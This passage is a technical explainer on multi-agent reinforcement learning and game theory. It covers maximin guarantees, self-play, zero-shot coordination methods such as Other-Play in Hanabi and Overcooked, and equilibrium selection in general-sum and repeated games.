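In the small game, if agent 1 plays U with probability 0.28, it earns 2.88 and agent 2 loses 2.88, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 therefore has no self-interested reason to prefer L or R. It should play L with probability 0.56 to protect itself, but that is not a prediction that it will.

A real prediction could be worth a lot more. These are agent 1's returns against four opponents, each of which plays L with the same probability in every round:

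| Probability of L | Maximin policy | Always U | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.88 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.88 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 0.56 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| 1 | 2.88 | 4 | 2 |

Agent 1 could earn 4 by always playing D against an opponent that always plays R, but it would give up its protection against a switch to L, which would leave it with 2. The same trade-off applies to minimax-Q, which keeps to the equilibrium policy even when the opponent is easy to exploit.

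Garrido-Merchán shows that results against a weak opponent can be misleading. In a two-state game worth 4.74 to the row player, one pair of fixed policies gives the row player 6.71. The extra 1.97 comes from the column player's mistakes. Judging the row player's policy on its own would require testing it against a best response.

Knowing an opponent's rewards and that it is rational may not be enough to predict its actions. In Matching Pennies, the player who wins when the coins match should choose heads if it expects heads and tails if it expects tails, and the other player should do the reverse. Each action is therefore reasonable given some belief about the other player, and each of those beliefs is itself reasonable. So neither action can be ruled out, even if both players are rational and both know it. The equilibrium, in which both players toss a fair coin, requires the further assumption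 that each player's belief about the other is correct.

In some zero-sum games, an agent can predict its opponent's action. In Crandall and Goodrich's competitive game, the column player does better with c whatever the row player does, so a rational column player will choose it. But the same is true in their conflicting-interest game, which is general-sum, so the prediction doesn't depend on the game being zero-sum.

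### Self-play

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. Murphy explains that in chess, one policy can play both sides. The state lists the player's own pieces and then the opponent's, so on Black's turn the program swaps the two lists and the policy plays Black as its own side. The opponent then becomes part of the environment, and single-agent methods can improve the policy.

Training a policy against a copy of itself is sound in a two-player zero-sum game. The copy has exactly the opposite reward, so it exploits the policy's mistakes, and an equilibrium policy found through this self-play is also a maximin policy. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, point out that such a policy will therefore earn at least the value of the game against an opponent it never faced in training.

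But self-play has to reach an equilibrium first. Murphy says it provably does so in zero-sum games with perfect information, such as chess and Go. When players move at the same time or hide their cards, self-play can cycle through policies without reaching an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that learns to beat its latest copy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and every version can be beaten.

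One remedy is fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past play. In two-player zero-sum games, the average converges to an equilibrium, which in rock-paper-scissors is to play each throw a third of the time. Garrido-Merchán therefore calls it a mistake to report the final policy from this kind of training instead of the average.

Because the two players' rewards sum to zero, a policy that plays both sides always has an average return of zero, so that average can't show whether the policy is improving. *GameSmith* (2026), which trains a language model on a large collection of generated two-player games, therefore treats each side in turn as the learner and holds the other side's actions fixed. It also compares results separately for each side, because most games favour whoever moves first.

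*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that if the training method scores the same answer as +r in one role and −r in the other, and puts both scores in one group, the two learning signals cancel exactly and the model learns nothing about the game. Using separate groups or separate copies of the policy for the two roles avoids this problem.

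### Keeping level without seeing any payoffs

An agent can sometimes get a guarantee on its payoff without knowing any rewards, even its own. In 2010, Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz showed this for repeated zero-sum games with interchangeable roles, such as rock-paper-scissors. Such a game has a value of zero, and a player who sees only the opponent's actions can stay close to that value by imitating the opponent.

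*Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Ablin and Cohen, 2025) extends the result to Markov games. The learner plays T episodes of H steps each. It sees the states and the opponent's actions but not the payoffs, and it does not know the transition probabilities. The opponent may know everything and base its actions on the whole history of the episode.

The game must be zero-sum and symmetric, and Ablin and Cohen consider three versions of symmetry:

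- In every state, swapping the two players' actions reverses the sign of the payoff.
- Swapping the players' policies reverses the sign of the expected total for the whole game, for policies that depend only on the current state.
- Swapping the policies reverses the sign of the total even for policies that depend on the history.

The version that applies to each state is the most general, although it looks like the strictest. Ablin and Cohen prove that any game with either of the other symmetries can be rewritten as a game with symmetry in every state, without changing the expected total for any pair of policies.

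Their algorithm keeps a table of made-up payoffs, all initially zero. Before each episode, the learner computes a maximin policy for this table and plays it. Suppose that in some state the learner plays action a and the opponent plays action b. The learner lowers the made-up payoff for (a, b) a little and raises the one for (b, a) by the same amount, which makes it more likely to play b in that state next time. Whatever it lost at (a, b), it would win back at (b, a), so it breaks even if the two outcomes occur about equally often.

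After T episodes of H steps each, the expected size of the learner's total gain or loss is at most of order n√(T|S|H), where n is the number of actions, |S| is the number of states, and the payoff at each step lies between −1 and 1. With 4 actions, 100 states and 10 steps, and ignoring the constant in the bound, the expected size of the average gain or loss per episode after a million episodes is at most about 0.13, compared with a maximum of 10 for a single episode. Ablin and Cohen also prove that no learner can improve on this order in the worst case.

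However, the method guarantees only a draw. The learner does not find out the game's payoffs and can't take advantage of a weak opponent. The method also doesn't apply directly to the small game, which favours agent 1. But Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Securing Equal Share* that such a game becomes symmetric if the players draw lots for the two roles before each episode.

### Hidden cards

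In poker, a player knows the opponent's rewards but not the full state. The opponent's actions are harder to predict because they depend on cards the player hasn't seen. Garrido-Merchán points out that a single agent facing a hidden state can act on its beliefs about that state. With two agents, each also needs beliefs about what the other has seen and what the other believes.

The guarantee still holds in two-player poker, because a policy can still be a rule that turns what a player has seen into probabilities for each action. A common method for finding a policy with this guarantee is counterfactual regret minimisation. At each decision, it calculates how much better the other actions would have done and shifts probability towards the better ones. The average policy converges to an equilibrium. Murphy lists two programs that beat professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em: DeepStack,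 which combined this method with neural networks, and Libratus, which used a related method without them.

### Three or more players

The guarantee no longer holds with a third player. Ge and colleagues use a voting game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, they all get 0. Otherwise the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the odd one out loses 1. The payoffs always add to zero, and the game is symmetric, so a player who knows its own payoffs knows everybody's.

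Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1. But the equilibria aren't interchangeable, because a player who follows the first while its two opponents follow the second loses 1 in every round. A player can guarantee itself at most −1/2, by tossing a fair coin, but if it knew what the others would do, it could always get at least 0. The two sides of the minimax equation are therefore no longer equal, and the player needs to predict what its opponents will do.

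Self-play settles on 0 or 1 without regard to what the eventual opponents do. Ge and colleagues want a learner to earn at least an equal share of the total payoff, which is 0 in a zero-sum game. They prove that no method can ensure this in every symmetric game unless the opponents all use the same strategy and are limited in how they adapt, and the learner models them. They argue that these conditions fit online gaming platforms with many players, and they give algorithms that come close to an equal share against opponents whose strategies are fixed or change slowly.

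Opponents can also team up. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, generated 1,000 random symmetric games with three players and two actions. They fixed one player's policy and checked whether the other two faced a social dilemma, in which both would gain by cooperating but greed, fear or both discourage cooperation. They found such a dilemma for at least one fixed policy in 54% of the games. The figure depends on how they drew the payoffs, but it suggests that these dilemmas are common.

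Learning agents did badly in two three-player games with a fixed total payoff. In Matching, the players share a total of 1, and a player whose choice differs from the other two gets nothing. Two learners facing a player who never changes its action could get 1/2 each by both choosing the opposite action. Unless they started there, they drifted to the third player's action and got 1/3 each. In Odd One Out, where the player who differs takes everything, two learners could average 3/8 each but ended up with nothing.

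Hughes and colleagues also tried a longer game, Gifting, in which three players start with five chips each. On each turn, a player gives a chip to another player or throws one away. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, which is split in a tie. Two players who swapped chips with each other would win 1/2 each. Independent learners threw all their chips away and tied three ways. When the researchers replaced one learner with a program that copied another learner's gifts, the copied learner began to give and the pair won.

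Binding contracts also let the learners form alliances. Two agents who could sign contracts shut out a third who couldn't. When all three could sign, they competed for partners and their rewards fluctuated. The players knew that their payoffs added up to a constant, but they couldn't infer from this who would side with whom.

Self-play still has a guarantee in some games with many players. MacQueen and Wright look for games that are close to a set of two-player games, one for each pair of players, where each pair's payoffs add up to a constant. The voting game does not have this structure, because being outvoted depends on both opponents at once.

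Even when a game splits exactly into two-player games, an equilibrium strategy may not protect a player whose opponents change their strategies. In an example from MacQueen and Wright, players 1 and 2 attack each other while player 0 relaxes, and this is an equilibrium. If players 1 and 2 both attack player 0 instead, player 0 loses twice the stake of a single attack. MacQueen and Wright therefore add a condition called subgame stability, which requires that whenever the whole group is at or near an equilibrium, each pair is also near an equilibrium of its own two-player game.

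Suppose the payoffs are within δ of such a collection, and no player could gain more than γ by changing its policy in any of the two-player games. Then a policy learned through self-play does at most (n − 1)γ + 2δ worse against new opponents than it did in training, where n is the number of players. This bound holds for self-play by methods whose average regret against any fixed action shrinks to zero.

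In tests on a three-player version of Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards, δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004 among the policies that self-play found, which puts the bound at about 0.026. When policies from different training runs were mixed, the bound overestimated the actual losses by a factor of 2.5 on average. These figures apply only against opponents that also learned by self-play. Both δ and γ were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which self-trained players do badly with unfamiliar partners.

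## Does a shared reward tell an agent what its partner will do?

Two agents with a shared reward want the same thing, but each still has to guess what the other will do. Their optimal joint plans are not generally interchangeable, unlike the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game, so agents that learn their parts of different optimal plans may earn nothing together.

### What a shared reward settles

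A shared reward gives the agents a single objective, so "the best joint plan" has a clear meaning. Garrido-Merchán points out that a central planner who sees the state and directs every agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, with joint actions in place of actions. At least one best plan is deterministic and depends only on the current state. In the shared version of the small game, the value V of the best plan is the largest of 4, V/2, 1 + V/2 and 2 + V/2, so V is 4. The planner's main difficulty is the number of joint actions, which is almost ten million for ten agents with five actions each.

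A shared reward also removes any motive to mislead. If the agents can talk, one may announce its action and the others may follow, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The others gain nothing by ignoring the announcement.

For this to work, the rewards have to be identical, not just similar. Two people who want the same prize have similar goals, but only one can win it. Even teammates may each want to score the winning point. Hammond and colleagues think that people rarely share exactly the same objective, whereas a designer can easily give two AI systems the same one.

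The planner's solution also requires someone to give the agents orders while they work. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a central scheduler directs a fleet of warehouse robots, so the fleet is effectively a single agent. If the network becomes unreliable and each robot has only its own sensors, a best plan still exists, but each robot has to choose its own part, and the parts have to come from the same plan.

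### Two best plans in the small game

In the shared version of the small game, both agents receive 4 at (U, L), which ends the game, and they receive 0 at (U, R), 1 at (D, L) and 2 at (D, R). Playing (U, L) at once earns 4. Playing (D, R) forever earns 2 + 1 + 1/2 + …, which is also 4. If each agent sticks to one action, their return is:

| | Agent 2 always plays L | Agent 2 always plays R |
|---|---|---|
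| **Agent 1 always plays U** | 4 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 always plays D** | 2 | 4 |

Both plans are equilibria. Each agent knows every reward and knows that its partner wants a return of 4, but it cannot tell which plan the partner is following.

Caution can make things worse. Suppose each agent thinks the other is equally likely to be following either plan. Agent 1 then expects a reward of 2 from U and 3 from D, so it plays D. Agent 2 expects 3 from L and 2 from R, so it plays L. They play (D, L) and receive a reward of 2. If both notice the problem and switch in the same round, they play (U, R) and receive 0.

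Agent 1 does have a fallback. Its own rewards are the same as in the zero-sum version, so playing U with probability 0.28 still guarantees it 2.88 whatever its partner does. The agents can do slightly better by trial and error. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a method that Boutilier published in 1999, in which agents pick at random among the best actions until they happen to match. If both toss a fair coin and then stick to a plan once they match, their expected return W satisfies:

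W = 1/2 × 4 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × W/2

This gives W = 3. The agents would have earned 4 if they had agreed on a plan beforehand, and even the coin-tossing works only if both follow it.

In game theory, equilibrium selection is the problem of settling on one of several equilibria. Garrido-Merchán concludes that when there are several best plans, agents choosing separately have no general way to pick matching parts unless they share a tie-breaking rule or a source of randomness.

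### Settling for the safer outcome

Agents can also fail to coordinate when one plan is clearly better than the others. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, they get 4 each. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. A hunter should choose stag only if the chance that the other will do so is above 3/4.

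Garrido-Merchán calculates what learners end up doing if they usually choose the better action but sometimes make mistakes. When mistakes are rare, the pair hunts hare with probability 0.99995, although both would prefer to hunt stag together.

The hunters' rewards are not quite shared, because when they choose differently, one gets 3 and the other gets 0. If they split whatever they catch, each gets 1.5 in that case, and stag becomes the better choice once the chance that the partner hunts stag is above 3/8. Sharing the reward means a hunter needs much less confidence in its partner to choose stag. But two hunters who expect each other to hunt hare will still both hunt hare, since switching to stag alone would cut each one's reward from 3 to 1.5.

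The climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, has a fully shared reward and a much larger penalty for a mismatch. Each agent picks A, B or C, with agent 1 choosing the row, and both receive the number in the cell:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A planner would choose (A, A) immediately. Now suppose that two agents learn separately, each averaging the rewards it has received for each of its own actions. Early on, both try all three actions about equally often:

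1. Agent 1's averages are about −6.3 for A, −5.7 for B and 1.7 for C. Agent 2's are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both move to C and earn 5.
2. With agent 2 mostly playing C, agent 1 discovers that B pays 6, and switches.
3. With agent 1 mostly playing B, agent 2 discovers that B pays 7, and switches.

The agents now both play B, earn 7, and don't switch. If one tries A while the other plays B, they lose 30, so they don't discover that both playing A would earn 11.

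Learners can do worse if neither can raise the reward by switching away from the safe action alone. Garrido-Merchán gives a similar game with equilibria worth 10, 6 and 4, in which the reward is −20 if one agent plays for the 10 and the other for the 6. Against a partner who is still exploring and picks each action equally often, the three actions average −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33, so both learners choose the third. If one of them then switches alone, the reward drops to 0, so they keep collecting 4 instead of 10.

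Researchers call this mistake relative overgeneralisation. The learner underrates an action whose rewards were low only because its partner was exploring. Several remedies make the learner more optimistic by starting its estimates high, raising them faster than it lowers them, or ignoring some of its worst results. In the climbing game, an agent that remembered only the best reward for each action would rate A at 11 and choose it. Garrido-Merchán warns that no convergence theorem justifies these remedies. Optimism also can't help in the small game, where U and D have the same best return.

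### Partners who have never met

The difficulty is greatest when agents train apart and then have to cooperate straight away. Treutlein and colleagues imagine robots that avoid collisions by swerving. Each pair that trains together learns to swerve either left or right. Either choice works within the pair, but robots from different pairs crash half the time.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, call the task of cooperating with a separately trained partner zero-shot coordination. The agents' designers may agree in advance on a training method, but they can't compare the resulting policies. For example, self-driving cars from different companies will meet in traffic situations that the companies didn't plan for together.

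"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination uses a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. If every lever gives a reward of 1, the best they can do is pick at random, which earns 0.1 on average. If one lever gives 0.9 instead, picking at random among the other nine earns 1/9, or about 0.11, on average, while the odd lever earns 0.9 if both strangers choose it.

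People solve many such puzzles with outside knowledge. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York might both head for a famous landmark. Hu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the levers have no names or positions that both players can recognise, so the players have only the rewards to go on.

Self-play never chooses the lever worth 0.9. Two agents that train together can settle on any one of the other nine and earn 1, but an agent from another training run will probably have settled on a different lever. Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, changes the training in the following way:

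1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling states, actions and observations that leave every reward and every probability unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways of reshuffling the nine levers that pay 1.
2. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a random relabelling for each agent separately. The agents play the same game, but under different labels.
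3. The agents learn to maximise their shared return under these conditions.

Self-play searches for the policies π₁ and π₂ that maximize the agents' expected return J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play searches for the policies that maximize the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all the symmetries φ, where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling.

Under Other-Play, an agent that always pulls one particular lever worth 1 faces a partner who pulls each of the nine levers worth 1 equally often, so the pair's average reward is 1/9. Relabelling never moves the lever worth 0.9, because no other lever has that value. All agents trained by Other-Play therefore learn to pull it.

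A common alternative is to train an agent against a varied group of partners, but this works less well here if the partners came from self-play. Treutlein and colleagues note that the best response to such a group is to choose at random among the nine levers, which earns 1/9 on average.

### Hanabi in 2020

In the card game Hanabi, the players build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5 and share a reward, their joint score, which can reach 25. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and they can use a turn to give a hint about the colour or number of a partner's cards. Three wrong plays end the game.

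The colours are interchangeable, which gives Other-Play its symmetries. Hu and colleagues added it to a learning method called the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). They also tested a version of SAD with an extra task, in which the agent learns to predict whether a card is playable, safe to discard or unknown. They trained twelve agents with each method, varying the networks and the random starting points, and then paired them with each other. These were the average scores in 2020:

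| Training method | With its training partner (self-play) | With other agents (cross-play) |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are nearly equal, so the differences in cross-play can't be seen from them. The plain SAD agents had learned private codes. One agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

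Other-Play did not remove every code. One agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and reshuffling the colours does not change that code. The extra task improved cross-play in a different way, by encouraging agents to act on what they knew about the cards.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game of Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. The players knew Hanabi but were not experts, and nobody told them how the agents worked. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. With the same shuffled decks, the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons and tied in two. Even so, 45% of its games ended early because of three wrong plays, compared with 85% for the self-play agent.

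### Conventions that relabelling misses

Other-Play can't help in the small game because all four rewards are different. No relabelling leaves the game unchanged, so Other-Play reduces to self-play.

*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in a game about a pet. Alice can see whether the pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. Both get a reward of 10 if he correctly guesses a cat, 11 if he correctly guesses a dog, and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by switching a light on, for a reward of 0.01, or leaving it off. She can also remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, for a reward of −5, or end the game for a reward of 1.

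Signalling with the light reduces the reward least, but it needs a code. "On means dog" and "on means cat" are equally good, and each gives a reward of about 10.5 if both players use it. If they use different codes, Bob always guesses wrong. Removing the barrier gives 5.5 on average and needs no code. Other-Play doesn't find the barrier solution, because cats and dogs give different rewards and so are not interchangeable.

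Muglich and colleagues therefore use a broader kind of symmetry. An expected-return symmetry is a relabelling that turns the best joint policies into equally good ones, even if it changes the game itself. Swapping the meanings of the light is one example. The definition is restricted to policies that sometimes explore, to exclude relabellings that do harm in rarely visited situations.

The designer doesn't have to know these symmetries in advance. Each training run first produces several policies by self-play and freezes them. It then searches for relabellings of the actions and observations under which the frozen policies still score well, and trains a new policy by Other-Play with those relabellings. In the pet game, agents trained this way learned to remove the barrier.

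In Hanabi, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 24.04 with their training partners and 4.02 with partners they had not trained with. Other-Play raised the second score to 8.61 when it used all 120 ways of reshuffling the colours, and to 21.64 when it used 11 learned symmetries instead. The 21.64 is close to the best score from 2020, but Muglich and colleagues started from a different learning method and did not use the extra task about playable cards.

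Results were weaker in Overcooked V2, a benchmark based on a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and each may know things the other doesn't. In the one layout tested, cross-play scores rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but scores with training partners fell from about 162 to 28.

Ties can remain even with this method. Muglich and colleagues describe two players who choose between two levers twice and score when they match. If they match in the first round, they can score again by both repeating their choice or both switching. No relabelling turns one plan into the other, so agents from one training run may learn to repeat and agents from another to switch.

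Treutlein and colleagues prove that Other-Play is not always optimal under its own assumptions, because several policies that don't work together can tie for the highest Other-Play score. They add a tie-breaking rule and prove that the new version is optimal. They then argue that this defeats the purpose, since agreeing on an arbitrary rule is the kind of advance arrangement that strangers lack. They suggest letting designers share only high-level ideas for a learning method, and not code, parameters or random seeds.

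### Practising in many kitchens

Another way to discourage private codes is to keep changing the environment. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, train a single policy to play both roles, but change the layout every episode.

In one small game, a red agent and a blue agent must reach two different green squares. On a fixed grid, self-play might teach red to go up and blue to go down, which fails when red meets a blue agent that also goes up. If the squares and starting positions keep changing, "red goes up" no longer works and the agents need a more general rule. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a layout they had not practised, while a perfect partner would have scored 0.955.

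Jha and colleagues then built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens for Overcooked. They kept the five standard kitchens out of training, yet with unfamiliar partners their agents still beat agents that had trained in those five. On 100 other new layouts, two leading methods that train in a single kitchen scored zero.

High cross-play scores can be misleading if every training run produces the same habit, such as always walking clockwise. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired their agents with agents from different training methods, and their own agents still did well. Extra training in one standard kitchen improved cross-play there but hurt performance in new kitchens.

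Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people to play with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The agents with varied training scored higher than agents that had practised with a varied group of partners, but lower than E3T, a method that trains in the test kitchen itself and adds randomness to the partner's actions. Players still rated the agents with varied training as better partners than E3T, and bumped into them less often. The researchers suggest that these agents learned a general habit of keeping out of the way, which can lower the score when the human partner plays badly.

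### How agents come to know each other's policies

Agents that train together learn what to expect from each other. If one starts swerving left, the other earns more by swerving left too, and both policies adapt until they are compatible. Neither agent needs an explicit model of its partner, because each policy has adapted to the other.

Designers can go further by having the agents share parameters, so that one neural network controls them all and receives each agent's own observations in turn. An agent can then, in principle, predict its partner by computing what it would do in the partner's place. But this doesn't always make cooperation easier, because two identical agents that have to reach different squares must either be able to tell their roles apart or choose at random.

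Knowing a partner's policy is also not enough to predict its action if the partner has private information. Garrido-Merchán describes two rescuers looking for a victim who is equally likely to be behind a left or a right door. Each rescuer gets a signal about the victim's location that the other can't see and that is correct 80% of the time. They score 10 if both choose the victim's door, −10 if both choose the other door, and a different penalty if they choose different doors.

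Suppose each agent knows that the other will follow its signal. Their signals agree only 68% of the time, so neither can be sure where the other will go. If splitting up costs 20, following the signals earns 0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 − 0.32 × 20, or −0.4 on average. They would do better to ignore their signals and both always go to one agreed door, which earns 0 on average. Both doors are equally good for this, so the agents again have to choose between two equally good plans.

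What agents learn about a partner in training may not apply to other partners. Hu and colleagues' plain SAD agents failed with new partners in Hanabi, even though the rules and the reward were the same as in training. Sharing a network within a training run would not have solved this, because agents from another run would have shared a different network.

Hammond and colleagues show the same problem with language models that learned different driving customs. They further trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on written questions and answers about driving rules. One copy learned the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian rule of moving left. A separate model, GPT-4 Vision, described simulated road scenes in words. Each copy then chose an action, such as changing lane or keeping its speed, as an ambulance approached from behind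 on a two-lane road.

Both drivers shared the goal of letting the ambulance through. A run counted as a failure if their moves conflicted and blocked its path. The models with different customs failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), while two models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40 (5%).

The experiment is simple, and Hammond and colleagues caution that it may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous steering. They don't report a test with two models trained on the same country's rules, which would show how many failures came from the conflicting rules and how many from the extra training itself. They also suggest that AI systems built from the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another, which fits the low failure rate of the unmodified models.

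## Why can a general-sum agent not work out what the others will do?

Two drivers who both want to let an ambulance through can still get in its way, because their shared goal doesn't settle who moves where. A general-sum agent has this problem too, usually with less information, since it may not know what the other agents want. Even if it does, the game may have several equilibria that give the agents different rewards. In games with more than one state, knowing accurately what every action is worth to every agent may still not be enough to work out their policies.

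### Unknown rewards

Agent 1 has the same rewards in both general-sum versions of the small game. Agent 2 is an L-lover in one version, earning 1 for playing L, and an R-lover in the other, earning 1 for playing R.

The L-lover should play L in every round, whatever agent 1 does. L earns 1 immediately. R earns nothing now and can lead to at most a reward of 1 in every later round. Those later rewards are worth 2 at the start of the next round, which discounts to 1 now, so the L-lover never gains by waiting. The R-lover should always play R, which earns 1 every time and never ends the game.

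Against the L-lover, always playing U earns agent 1 a return of 4 and always playing D earns 2. Against the R-lover, U earns 0 and D earns 4.

In the first version, the agents play (U, L) in equilibrium and get returns of 4 and 1. In the second, they play (D, R) forever and get 4 and 2. If agent 1 thinks both versions are equally likely, always playing U earns 2 on average and always playing D earns 3. Its maximin policy earns 2.88 in either version.

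Agent 1 can't resolve the question by studying its own side of the game more carefully. These are the stage games for the two versions, assuming that both agents expect equilibrium play in later rounds:

| | (U, L) | (U, R) | (D, L) | (D, R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1, both versions** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Agent 2, L-lover** | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| **Agent 2, R-lover** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

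Agent 1's row is the same in both versions, even after adding future rewards, yet agent 1 should play U in one and D in the other. Once agent 1 is told which version it is playing, it no longer has to guess.

### Several equilibria that pay differently

In other games, the uncertainty remains when both agents know all the rewards. The standard example is the couple who want to go out together but disagree about where, which game theorists call the battle of the sexes. Garrido-Merchán uses these payoffs, with the opera lover choosing the row:

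| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Going together to either partner's favourite event is an equilibrium, but each partner gets a higher reward from their own favourite. With a shared reward, either agent could announce a plan and the other would go along with it. Here each partner wants to make the announcement. If the opera lover has already bought two tickets and says so, they both go to the opera. If both insist on their own favourite, they spend the evening apart, and the same happens if both give way.

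There is also an equilibrium in which both partners randomise. Each must be indifferent between the two venues, since otherwise it would choose the better one. If the opera lover goes to the opera with probability p, the football lover expects p from the opera and 2(1 − p) from the football, and these are equal when p is 2/3. By the same reasoning, the football lover goes to the football with probability 2/3. They miss each other with probability 5/9, and each earns only 2/3 on average, less than the 1 it would get if they always met at the other's favourite venue. Each could have guaranteed itself 2/3 without predicting anything, by choosing its own favourite one time in three.

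A shared signal helps the couple coordinate. If they toss a coin and both follow the result, each earns 1.5 on average and neither gains by ignoring it. Signals can do more than pick between equilibria, as Garrido-Merchán shows with the game of chicken. Each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each driver earns about 4.67 on average.

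Now suppose a mediator draws an outcome at random and privately tells each driver what to do. Half the time it tells both to swerve, and otherwise it tells one of them, chosen at random, to go straight and the other to swerve. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so going straight earns 7 and swerving would earn 6. A driver told to swerve thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other will swerve too, so both actions are worth 4.67 and it has no reason to disobey. Each driver now earns 5.25 on average. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. The drivers can predict each other better because they agreed beforehand to listen to the same mediator, and they could not predict each other this well from the payoffs alone.

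People who build agents could also agree beforehand on how to rank the outcomes. In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Clifton and Riché suggest that they agree on a welfare function, such as the sum of the agents' returns, even before they know what environment the agents will face. This would rule out many equilibria, but several outcomes can still tie for the highest welfare, as Clifton and Riché acknowledge. In the battle of the sexes, for example, the payoffs add up to 3 whether both players go to the opera or both go to the football.

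### Playing the same game again and again

A game that is predictable when played once can become unpredictable when repeated. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, two rational players both defect.

Suppose instead that they play forever and can see what happened in earlier rounds. One possible policy is grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. If both players follow it, each earns 3 in every round, for a return of 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for a return of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when γ is 1/2 or more. At γ = 0.6, cooperating earns 7.5 and defecting earns 6.5.

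Always defecting is still an equilibrium, and there are many others. The players could take turns, with one defecting in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, and both defect forever if either departs from this pattern. A player whose turn it is to earn nothing can either accept this, for a return of 5γ/(1 − γ²), or defect and earn 1 in every round from then on. Accepting is at least as good when γ is 1/4 or more. So at γ = 0.4 the players can sustain taking turns but not steady cooperation.

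The general result is the folk theorem. A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to. For any pair of average payoffs that some mixture of outcomes achieves and that gives each player more than its minmax value, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those payoffs if the players are patient enough. Garrido-Merchán states the version that Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986, in which the players see all past actions and share a public source of randomness.

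In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player's minmax value is 1, so an equilibrium can give both players an average of 3, or one player 4.3 and the other 1.05. In the unequal case, player 2 always cooperates, while a public draw before each round lets player 1 defect 65% of the time. Any other move triggers permanent defection. At γ = 0.98, player 2 still does slightly better under this arrangement than by earning 1 forever. Both players are rational and know all the payoffs, but neither can tell from this whether the other expects equal treatment, a 65% concession or constant defection. According to Garrido-Merchán, a reader therefore learns almost nothing from a report that two agents reached an equilibrium of this game.

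Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem because the players' minmax values add up to zero. No outcome can give both players more than their minmax values, so repeating the game adds no new equilibrium payoffs.

The other agent's behavior also depends on whether it has a memory. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has only one state, so an agent whose policy depends only on the state can't react to earlier rounds. Two such agents can only defect in equilibrium, but agents that remember a single bit, such as whether anyone has defected yet, can sustain cooperation.

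Even two agents that both punish defection may do so differently. An agent playing grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection. Clifton and Riché prefer limited punishments, after which their agents return to cooperating. Both kinds of agent behave the same way until somebody defects, so another agent can't tell from their behavior which kind it is facing.

### A table of values that leaves out the policies

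The remaining obstacle arises only in games with several states. Many learning algorithms store Q-values, the stage-game entries from earlier, which add the reward for a joint action in a state to the discounted value of what follows. An agent can use these values to calculate an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game, or to find the best joint actions in a shared-reward game. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman prove in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (2005) that in some general-sum games, including very small ones, an agent cannot calculate an equilibrium policy from Q-values.

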